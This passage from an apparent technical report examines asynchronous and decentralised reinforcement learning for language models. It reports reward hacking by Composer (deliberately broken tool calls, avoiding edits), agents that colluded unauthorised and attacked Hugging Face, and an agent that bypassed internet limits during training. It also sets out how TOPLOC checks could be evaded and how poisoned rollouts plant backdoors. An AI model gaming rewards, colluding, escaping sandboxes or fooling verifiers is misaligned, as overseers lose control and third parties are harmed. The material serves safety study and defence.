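Composer also learned two ways to exploit the reward. One involved the tool calls it uses to read files and run commands, which must be in the correct format. The system originally discarded examples with invalid calls, so Composer learned to make an invalid call on tasks it was likely to fail. This kept the example out of training and avoided a negative reward.

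A simple calculation shows why broken calls raised the average reward mainly on hard tasks. Suppose success scores +1, failure scores −1 and a broken call, which is discarded, counts as 0. With a 30% chance of success, trying scores −0.4 on average, so a broken call is better. Trying becomes the better choice at 70%, where it averages +0.4. Cursor removed the advantage of broken calls by keeping them in the training data as negative examples.

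In the other exploit, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it had not written. Asking is often right, but nothing in the reward limited it, and Jackson and colleagues say the rate of edits would have dropped steeply if they had not intervened. They noticed the change through monitoring and modified the reward.

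The data was almost fresh, so staleness probably did not cause either exploit. The broken tool calls came from a rule about which data to keep, and an asynchronous system that discards late answers has a similar rule. Whether a model could learn to use lateness in this way is an open question. It would need some control over how long its answers take, which a language model has because it can write longer answers.

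Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is more likely to be caught in live training, because real users notice when the model fails to help them. That depends on the reward reflecting what users want. It did not in the case of the clarifying questions, and the company found the problem by tracking how often Composer edited code. Live training also exposes users to the bad habits while the model is still learning them.

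### The missing experiment on safety

No published experiment appears to vary staleness and then measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, deceives people or hacks its reward. The studies that vary staleness, such as *GAC* and the VCPO experiments by Huang and colleagues, mostly report reward and accuracy. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained a small model for 8,000 updates at each of five levels of staleness, and its accuracy on maths problems stayed between 46.3% and 46.6%. The model's refusals could have changed without affecting that score.

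Routine monitoring also leaves out safety. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) lists statistics for detecting policy drift in asynchronous systems, including KL divergence, effective sample size and shifts in reward, but none that measures safety.

The summarisation experiments by Noukhovitch and colleagues come closest to being an exception, because the gold model can reveal over-optimisation of the proxy. But the gold model measured only the quality of summaries, and a lower win rate can simply mean that the policy has learned less.

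To fill the gap, researchers could take one model with safety training and train copies of it on the same programming tasks with lags of, say, 0, 8, 32 and 128 updates. Some tasks would contain a deliberate loophole, such as tests the model can pass by editing the test file, and researchers would use hidden tests to detect when it does so. Every few hundred updates, they would also measure how often each copy refuses harmful requests, refuses harmless ones that look similar, and makes false claims about its own work.

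Stale runs learn more slowly, so copies should be compared at the same reward, not after the same number of updates. Otherwise a stale run might look safer only because it has changed less. All the copies would need the same learning rate, because learning rate affects forgetting in distillation. Measuring KL divergence on both the programming tasks and the harmful requests would show whether drift on the training task predicts the loss of refusals, as *RL's Razor* would suggest, or fails to predict it, as *RL Forgets!* implies it could.

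The test would also have to be fairly large. If two copies both refuse 95% of harmful requests, chance would typically produce a difference of about one percentage point between their measured refusal rates in a test with 1,000 requests. Variation between training runs would add to this difference, so each lag would need several runs.

One set of runs could keep all late answers while a second discards them. If refusals declined with lag in both sets, stale updates would be the likely cause. If refusals declined only in the second set, the filter that discards late answers would be the more likely cause, and developers could fix it without giving up asynchronous training.

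## Training with workers that cannot be trusted

The systems described so far ran on computers that their developers controlled. Volunteers or strangers with rented machines can also do much of the work, but the learner then trains on data that someone may have faked or tampered with.

### Why reinforcement learning suits outside computers

Other ways of spreading training over many computers move far more data. *Exploring the Robustness of Decentralized Training for Large Language Models* (Lu, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) describes systems in which each machine holds a few layers of the network and, at every step, passes intermediate results forwards and gradients backwards. Each machine receives only what its neighbour sends, so it has nothing to compare those numbers with and can't easily tell if they are false. One remedy is to do all the work twice, but according to *SENTINEL* (2026),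 which proposes a check that needs less computation, 160 of 320 machines would then only repeat the work of the others.

An actor in reinforcement learning returns text and a score. A 10,000-token answer takes up about 40 kilobytes, while the gradients of a model with 32 billion weights take up 128 gigabytes. The text can also arrive late, since asynchronous training tolerates some staleness. And anyone can read the answer and check whether it is right.

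The large transfer is from the learner to the actors, because every actor needs the new weights. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of the actors' BF16 weights do not change from one update to the next. The learner keeps a 32-bit copy of each weight, which can record changes too small to show up in BF16. A weight of 0.01, for example, has to change by about 0.00004 before its BF16 value changes. At a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, that takes about 13 updates in the same direction. Sending only the changed weights cuts the transfer for a 7-billion-weight model from 14 gigabytes to 140 megabytes, and the actors end up with exactly the same BF16 weights as if the learner had sent everything.

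### How INTELLECT-2 gathered rollouts

*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes what it calls the first globally distributed reinforcement learning run for a model of 32 billion weights. Prime Intellect kept the learner on its own trusted machines but let anyone with suitable hardware join as an actor. The actors did about 4.5 times as much computation as the learner.

Each round of training went as follows:

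1. The learner sent the new weights to relay servers, and the workers downloaded them from there. Each worker compared a checksum, a short code calculated from the file, with the learner's to make sure that its copy was intact.
2. A formula based on the worker's address, the round and the number of files it had already submitted determined which questions it answered. This stopped workers from choosing easy questions.
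3. The worker generated answers and uploaded them in a file with their rewards and a proof of the computation.
4. Trusted validators checked a random sample of the submitted data. The learner trained on accepted files. A rejected file led to a penalty and removal from the pool.

Sending out the 62 gigabytes of weights took 14 minutes on average. In the run with shorter answers, a full batch of checked answers was ready about 22 minutes after that, so the whole cycle took 36 minutes. The learner took only 22 minutes per round and would have had to wait for fresh answers, so it trained on answers from two rounds earlier. Each round contained eight updates, so the data was about 16 updates old at the start of a round and 23 at the end.

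In a preliminary test on a model with 1.5 billion weights, Jaghouar and colleagues found that reward rose as it did in synchronous training, even with a delay of four rounds. Larger models were less stable. The team put an upper limit on the importance ratio when the advantage was negative, a case in which standard PPO clipping sets none, and shrank large gradients aggressively. These changes delayed collapse in the 32-billion-weight models but did not rule it out.

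The finished model scored 78.8% on AIME 2024, compared with 76.6% for QwQ-32B, the model it started from. The two models scored almost the same on AIME 2025, and the finished model's score on an instruction-following test fell from 83.4% to 81.5%. The run showed that the arrangement works, but the gain in ability was small.

### How TOPLOC checks an answer

A worker could save money by running a smaller or less precise model than the one it was given. The proof in step 3 is meant to expose this using the TOPLOC method (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025). Just before a language model chooses a token, it computes a list of numbers called the final hidden state, which has 4,096 entries in an 8-billion-weight Llama model. These numbers depend on the weights and all the text so far. Every 32 tokens, the worker records the 128 largest, because rounding errors affect large values least.

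The record is only 258 bytes because the worker stores a polynomial that passes through all 128 points. For example, if the value at position 1 is 3 and the value at position 2 is 5, the line 2x + 1 passes through both, and the numbers 2 and 1 describe it fully. The validator runs the finished answer through the correct model, finds the 128 largest values, and compares them with the polynomial's values at those positions. Checking is up to 100 times faster than writing the answer because the validator can process all the tokens at once.

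Rounding keeps the values from ever matching perfectly, so TOPLOC allows some differences. A computer stores each number as an exponent, which gives its rough size, and a mantissa, which gives its exact place within that range. A proof fails if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the mantissas differ too much among the values whose exponents match. Ong and colleagues chose these limits after measuring how much the values differ in honest and altered runs.

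| What the worker ran | Exponents that differed, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| The correct model on other hardware or software | At most 28 |
| The correct model with a hidden instruction to praise tacos | At least 67 |
| The correct model with a hidden instruction to advertise a supplement | At least 95 |
| A different model | At least 125 |

In these tests, TOPLOC caught every altered model and prompt and never rejected an honest run.

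### What the tolerance lets through

Smaller changes, such as minor edits to the prompt or slight updates to the weights, are much harder to detect because they can look like ordinary rounding differences. Ong and colleagues say that the margin between BF16 and FP8 is also small, and that TOPLOC may distinguish them reliably only if the worker and the validator use the same hardware and software.

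Successive versions of a model in training differ only slightly. Miahi and Belilovsky found that more than 98% of BF16 weights were still identical after eight updates, and INTELLECT-2 used a learning rate a tenth of theirs. A worker that skipped a download and answered with older weights might therefore pass the check. That would do little harm to training that tolerates a delay of several rounds. But a worker could also fine-tune the model slightly to add an unwanted behavior, and limits that allow for differences between honest workers might let that through as well. Stricter limits would reject honest workers with unusual hardware.

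TOPLOC also doesn't detect which model generated the text. A worker could generate an answer with a weaker model, then run the correct model over it once to produce a valid proof. INTELLECT-2 therefore checked the probabilities of the answer's tokens under the correct model. Tokens generated by that model mostly have a high probability, while text from a weaker model contains an unusual number of tokens with a probability close to zero. To catch workers that stopped early to save computation, INTELLECT-2 also required each answer to reach the maximum length or end where the model gave stopping a probability above 10%.

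Jaghouar and colleagues describe a check that the rewards workers report lie within set bounds. On its own, this check would not catch a worker that reported a reward of 1 for a wrong answer.

Checking only a sample of files works well against people who cheat to save money. If validators inspected 10% of files, a worker that faked 20 would have an 88% chance of being caught. Sampling is weaker against someone who wants to change the model, because a single bad file would get through nine times out of ten.

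### Poisoned answers that earn full reward

Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, studied attackers of this kind. Their experiments had no trusted learner. Four participants each trained their own copy of a model, shared their answers with the others and scored everything they received. One of the four was an attacker, who supplied 25% of the answers. The attacker could submit answers that earned a high reward and also contained something harmful or irrelevant, but it could not directly change the other participants' weights or how they calculated rewards.

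The honest participants trained small Qwen models with 1.5 billion weights on school maths and programming problems, and their models picked up all four behaviours that the attackers tried to teach:

- Nearly all their answers contained an irrelevant phrase within about 40 rounds of training.
- Their answers became more than twice as long, which would make the model more expensive to run.
- In about 90% of relevant cases, they claimed that 2 + 2 or 2 × 2 equals 5.
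- Just over half their programs used a code library that an attacker could control.

Blagoev and colleagues also tried withholding the correct answers from the participants, but this did not help because the attacker could usually work them out. Penalising drift from the original model, as RLHF does, gave little protection and slowed the honest participants' learning.

The success of the attacks depended partly on how participants divided the work. When several participants answered the same question, attacks failed if only a very small share of participants were dishonest. A small share was still enough when each participant supplied the whole group of answers to a question, because the attacker also controlled the answers that GRPO compared with the poisoned ones.

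### Why a correct answer can carry a bad passage

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. Suppose four of the twelve answers in a group are right, and three of those four come from an attacker who has added an irrelevant sentence to each. The average reward is 0.33 and the standard deviation is 0.47, so each right answer gets an advantage of +1.41 and each wrong one gets −0.71. Training then makes the irrelevant sentence more likely, along with the correct calculation around it, because the attacker includes the sentence only in right answers. If it were equally common in right and wrong answers, the positive and negative updates would roughly cancel out.

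The effect shrinks as the honest models improve. If eight of the nine honest answers were right, the advantage of a right answer would be only +0.30. This fits the results for a model with 3 billion weights, where most of the attacks took longer to succeed.

In principle, an importance ratio could prevent the problem. If an attacker inserts a token with certainty and the learner would have chosen it once in 10,000 times, the correct ratio is 0.0001, and the token has almost no influence. However, the learner would need to know the token's true probability under the worker's process, and a dishonest worker can lie about it. INTELLECT-2 did not rely on workers for these probabilities, but recalculated them with its own weights at the start of each round. Every ratio then starts at 1, whoever wrote the text, so the ratios give no protection against inserted passages.

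### Two defences

Blagoev and colleagues tested two ways of filtering out poisoned answers. One uses the learner's model to check every token and rejects an answer if any token is not among the 50 most likely choices at that point. This check stopped the irrelevant phrase and the suspicious code library. It did not stop the false arithmetic, probably because "5" is a fairly plausible token after "2 + 2 =". It also could not stop the long answers, which the model had written itself. The method requires all participants to have the same weights.

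The other defence uses a separate language model to judge each answer and sets the reward to zero if that model flags it. This blocked the phrase and the code library completely. The false arithmetic spread for about 50 rounds before the honest models unlearned it, and the defence again failed to block the long answers. A limit on length would help, but it could cut off honest answers to hard problems.

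The table shows the share of answers each judge accepted in a separate test. A good judge would accept few poisoned answers and nearly all the good ones.

| Judge | False arithmetic | Irrelevant phrase | Good answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights, explains its criticism first | 7.4% | 38% | 83.2% |
| 14 billion, explains its criticism first | 1.5% | 3.8% | 74.8% |
| 14 billion, gives only a verdict | 19.4% | 86% | 95% |
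| 32 billion, explains its criticism first | 1.2% | 37% | 96% |

The 14-billion-weight judge used in the training runs was the best at catching the phrase, but it also rejected a quarter of the good answers. The largest judge often missed the phrase, perhaps because it focused on the maths. When the models in training acted as their own judges, they learned to accept everything, because training rewarded them for right answers but not for spotting bad ones.

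None of the attackers tried to get around the defences, for example by adding text that misleads the judge. An exact check would be stronger. If all machines produced identical results and every worker had to use a known random seed, a validator could regenerate each answer and reject any that differed. That would require removing the numerical differences between machines, which usually slows generation.

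### How far the results apply

Blagoev and colleagues did not test their attacks on INTELLECT-2. Its check for improbable tokens might have caught the irrelevant phrase, but it would probably have missed unnecessarily long answers, as their own token check did. The attacks might also take longer to work in a run like INTELLECT-2, whose learning rate was about 67 times lower than in their experiments. But one person can register many machines in an open network, so a few dishonest people could control a large share of them.

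Paying participants would give them a reason to cheat. In November 2025, Blagoev and colleagues knew of no active decentralised reinforcement learning system that did so. INTELLECT-2's design provided for rewards and penalties, but it ran on a test network. Miahi and Belilovsky have since described grail, a live system on the public internet in which validators check rollouts from "miners" and adjust their tolerances to differences in hardware. "Miner" usually means someone who earns money by running computers for a blockchain network. The word alone does not prove that grail pays its workers, but the 2025 statement may be out of date.

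Attacks at different stages of training can also reinforce one another. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights, using a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests if the prompt contained a certain phrase. Poisoning 2% of the refusal examples in supervised fine-tuning (about 90) made the backdoor work more than 90% of the time, but training with PPO on clean data then reduced its success rate to nearly zero. Poisoning 5% of the preference data for the reward model and PPO had little effect by itself. When both stages were poisoned, the backdoor survived.

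A developer who tested each stage separately would have considered both attacks harmless. Sanderson and colleagues left out GRPO because they consider it robust to poisoned preference data when one organisation runs the training. With outside workers, that condition no longer holds, and an attacker can poison the answers directly. Neither Sanderson's group nor Blagoev's tested whether a few poisoned rollouts could revive a backdoor already dormant in the starting model.

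## Parallel agents in OpenAI's 2026 incidents

A company that runs every worker on its own computers avoids dishonest participants, but its agents can still influence one another in ways it did not plan. This happened at OpenAI in July 2026, when agents that should have worked separately cooperated and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In September, a single agent in a training run got around OpenAI's limits on internet access.

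### The July attack

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could break into software. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, each requiring an agent to exploit a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the agents ran without the safeguards of its public products. Most of the attack came from an internal research model, and some from GPT-5.6 Sol.

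Two staff members from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research went to OpenAI to examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes tens of thousands of agents that were each supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them communicated through a shared internal service, sending more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 took part in the attack, which gave them access to Hugging Face's production systems and some private data. The figures are approximate, partly because METR used AI agents to read most of the transcripts and says such agents are often unreliable.

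The attack happened during an evaluation, not a training run. An evaluation normally tests a model with fixed weights, and OpenAI describes no weight updates from these runs, though it does not state that the weights were frozen. If they were frozen, the agents' behaviour changed over those days only because of what they had read and done, including reading one another's messages.

### What training had already reinforced

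The habit of leaving messages began before the evaluation. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces it to reinforcement learning runs in May and June. On 12 May, an agent that needed a missing file left a note asking other agents for it. The next day, other agents began to find such notes and add their own. OpenAI had not enabled communication in many of these training environments. It believes the habit spread from other tasks, in which it had trained its models to work together through an official tool.

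OpenAI later searched the recorded reasoning from one of the training runs behind the research model. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply during the run. Agents also probed the systems around them more often. Some of this behaviour earned them reward. For example, one agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original, but it gained access to the original and copied it. The copy scored well, so training reinforced the cheating, much as it reinforced Composer's invalid tool calls.

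No published account appears to attribute the incidents to stale data. OpenAI names four contributing patterns: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. Fresh data would not have removed the reward for copying the program. METR did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour, so this part of the explanation relies on OpenAI's analysis. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to examine whether such behaviour can be traced to specific reinforcement learning runs.

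In early July, OpenAI rebuilt the shared service after an outage, which erased the messages. By 8 July, agents had set up a new message board. They ran on the research model, which had trained while the old board existed, and the rebuild had not changed its weights. On 19 July, agents based on a different model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to the service. Behaviour can therefore persist through a model's weights or through anything that agents leave on a shared system, and each needs to be corrected separately.

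### Why a learner needs independent rollouts

A learner averages over many rollouts because their random errors tend to cancel out. This works less well if the errors are related. If each rollout gives an estimate with variance v, and any two estimates have a correlation of c, the average of n estimates has a variance of

v (1 + (n − 1)c) / n

The average of n independent estimates would have a variance of v/n, so the n rollouts are equivalent to only n / (1 + (n − 1)c) independent ones. With 10,000 rollouts and a correlation c of 0.01, that is about 99. Doubling the number of rollouts would barely increase this figure.

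Communication between agents can also bias the update. Suppose four agents attempt the same task under GRPO. Two read a note that contains the answer and get a reward of 1, while the other two work alone, fail and get 0. The agents that read the note get an advantage of +1 and the others −1, so the update makes agents more likely to look for notes and less likely to attempt the task themselves. OpenAI has not said that it used GRPO, but any method that rewards the result without checking how the agent got it has a similar problem.

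An importance ratio cannot correct for this, because the note is part of the reader's environment, just as Adam's braking is part of the environment for Bob's car. The note may also be older than the reader's weights, so an agent that has just loaded the newest policy can still follow advice from a version the learner replaced long ago.

The reward for an agent's own task also doesn't measure its effect on other agents. METR found that some agents risked ruining their own attempts by running experiments to gather information for the group. In training, such an agent would lose reward if it failed its task, while the agents that used its findings could gain reward.

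### Copies that fail together

Copies of a policy can fail together even without communicating, because they tend to respond to similar situations in similar ways. In OpenAI's tests before the attack, 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model. These tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board, so each was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one of the other tasks.

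Messages then linked the agents more closely. METR counted 533 agents that were active on the board when the attack began and had been there for at least four hours. More than 90% of them soon joined the attack. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work, directly or through other agents, from a single coordinating agent. OpenAI describes another agent that paused after recognising that running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised. A second agent then told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline.

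The agents also shared a mistaken belief, formed after reading the paper on ExploitGym, that the scoring software would reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. They had already worked out the flags for their tasks, and METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how flags were obtained, so the attack did not improve their scores. The hundreds of agents did not discover the error, because they drew on the same paper and passed the conclusion on to one another.

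The 90% figure does not show how a typical copy would behave. Agents usually found the board while looking for a way around an impossible task, so they were already more likely to cheat than the rest, and most of the tens of thousands of agents never took part. Identical weights also cannot fully explain the agents' behavior, because two different models were involved. Circumstances mattered too. In a later test, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software of its public products.

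### Rare acts and late corrections

Large-scale training gives even rare behaviour many chances to occur. Suppose a policy commits a harmful act once in 100,000 rollouts, and each update uses 10,000 rollouts. If the rollouts are independent, the chance of at least one harmful act per update is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 9.5%

or about one in ten. Over 100 updates, one would expect about ten such acts.

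If the learner then fixes the problem but the corrected weights take eight updates to reach the actors, the faulty policy will produce another 80,000 rollouts in the meantime, with a 55% chance of at least one more harmful act. If each update took 25 minutes, as a training step did for INTELLECT-3, the delay would last three hours and 20 minutes. In-flight updates would shorten it, and stopping the actors would be faster still because it does not depend on the learner.

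Learning the correction may also take a long time, because only about one batch in ten contains a harmful act that the learner could penalise.

These figures assume that harmful acts occur independently, but one agent's discovery may spread to others. Suppose the average rate stays the same but the acts come in groups of 100, with one group per 10 million rollouts. A safety test of a million rollouts would almost certainly detect independent acts, since it would include about ten on average, but it would miss grouped acts about 90% of the time. The developer could then find no harmful acts in testing and later face 100 at once.

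### The September training run

The September incident did occur during training. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes OpenAI's account. On 20 September, an agent had to find information about the author of a blog post, using only a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it found a way to reach a public chatbot outside OpenAI. It tested the chatbot by asking for the capital of France, received a correct answer, and then sent 18 more questions. In 14 of them it included clues from its task, and in the other four it asked for ways to get wider internet access.

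OpenAI's account describes a single agent rather than a group like the one in July. But a gap in the network controls caused the incident, and actors in a training run often share settings, so a gap that one agent finds may be open to thousands of others.

OpenAI says the reward already penalised this behaviour correctly, but this was evidently not enough to prevent it. That is one reason to have limits that work whatever the policy does, like those on the robot arms' movements.

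The monitoring system raised an alert, but the run failed to stop automatically, and staff were unsure whether it should have. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. A month earlier, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had set much shorter targets. The monitoring system was to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. For the most serious alerts, staff were then to pause the activity unless they established within another 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. At 25 minutes per update, two and a half hours is enough for six updates, or 60,000 rollouts in the example above.

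### Training pauses

After the July attack, OpenAI locked down the research model's weights, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model and others derived from it. Stopping so many copies and variants required finding them all, and OpenAI initially missed a saved version from the same family, which it shut down on 29 July.

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run remained on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. It also began to require monitoring for all reinforcement learning with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use to generate their output, which offsets some of the efficiency that asynchronous training is meant to provide.

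Anthropic paused training in some environments after its Claude models took unauthorised actions. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company used the pause to introduce real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the restricted environments in which agents run. Anthropic had previously argued that advancing capabilities did not require an immediate pause as long as it followed its safety rules.

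OpenAI's response to the September incident was broader than its August pause. The company abandoned training of the model involved and suspended all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

### Safety cases for training

OpenAI had a safety case that covered the September run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy in a particular setting. Developers need a similar argument before training begins, because agents can do harm while they are still learning.

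The safety case assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any successful attempt. The model did reach the internet. Monitoring alerted a reviewer, but the alert did not stop the run.

A safety case for parallel training also has to cover the possibility that safeguards fail together. Suppose each update uses 10,000 rollouts and two safeguards each fail in one in 1,000 rollouts. If the failures are independent, both fail in one in a million rollouts, or about once every 100 updates. If the same configuration error disables both, they fail together in one in 1,000 rollouts, or about ten times per update. OpenAI has since added controls at two independent layers to block the route the agent used.

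### Training resumes

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October and disclosed the restart on 23 October. During the 11-day pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that some agents escaped and that they again found ways to communicate across the boundaries between them.

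OpenAI says it fixed the weaknesses and found no internet route that agents could easily exploit while hiding their activity from its monitors. On 22 October, however, METR and Redwood Research reported several other weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched all those that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times.
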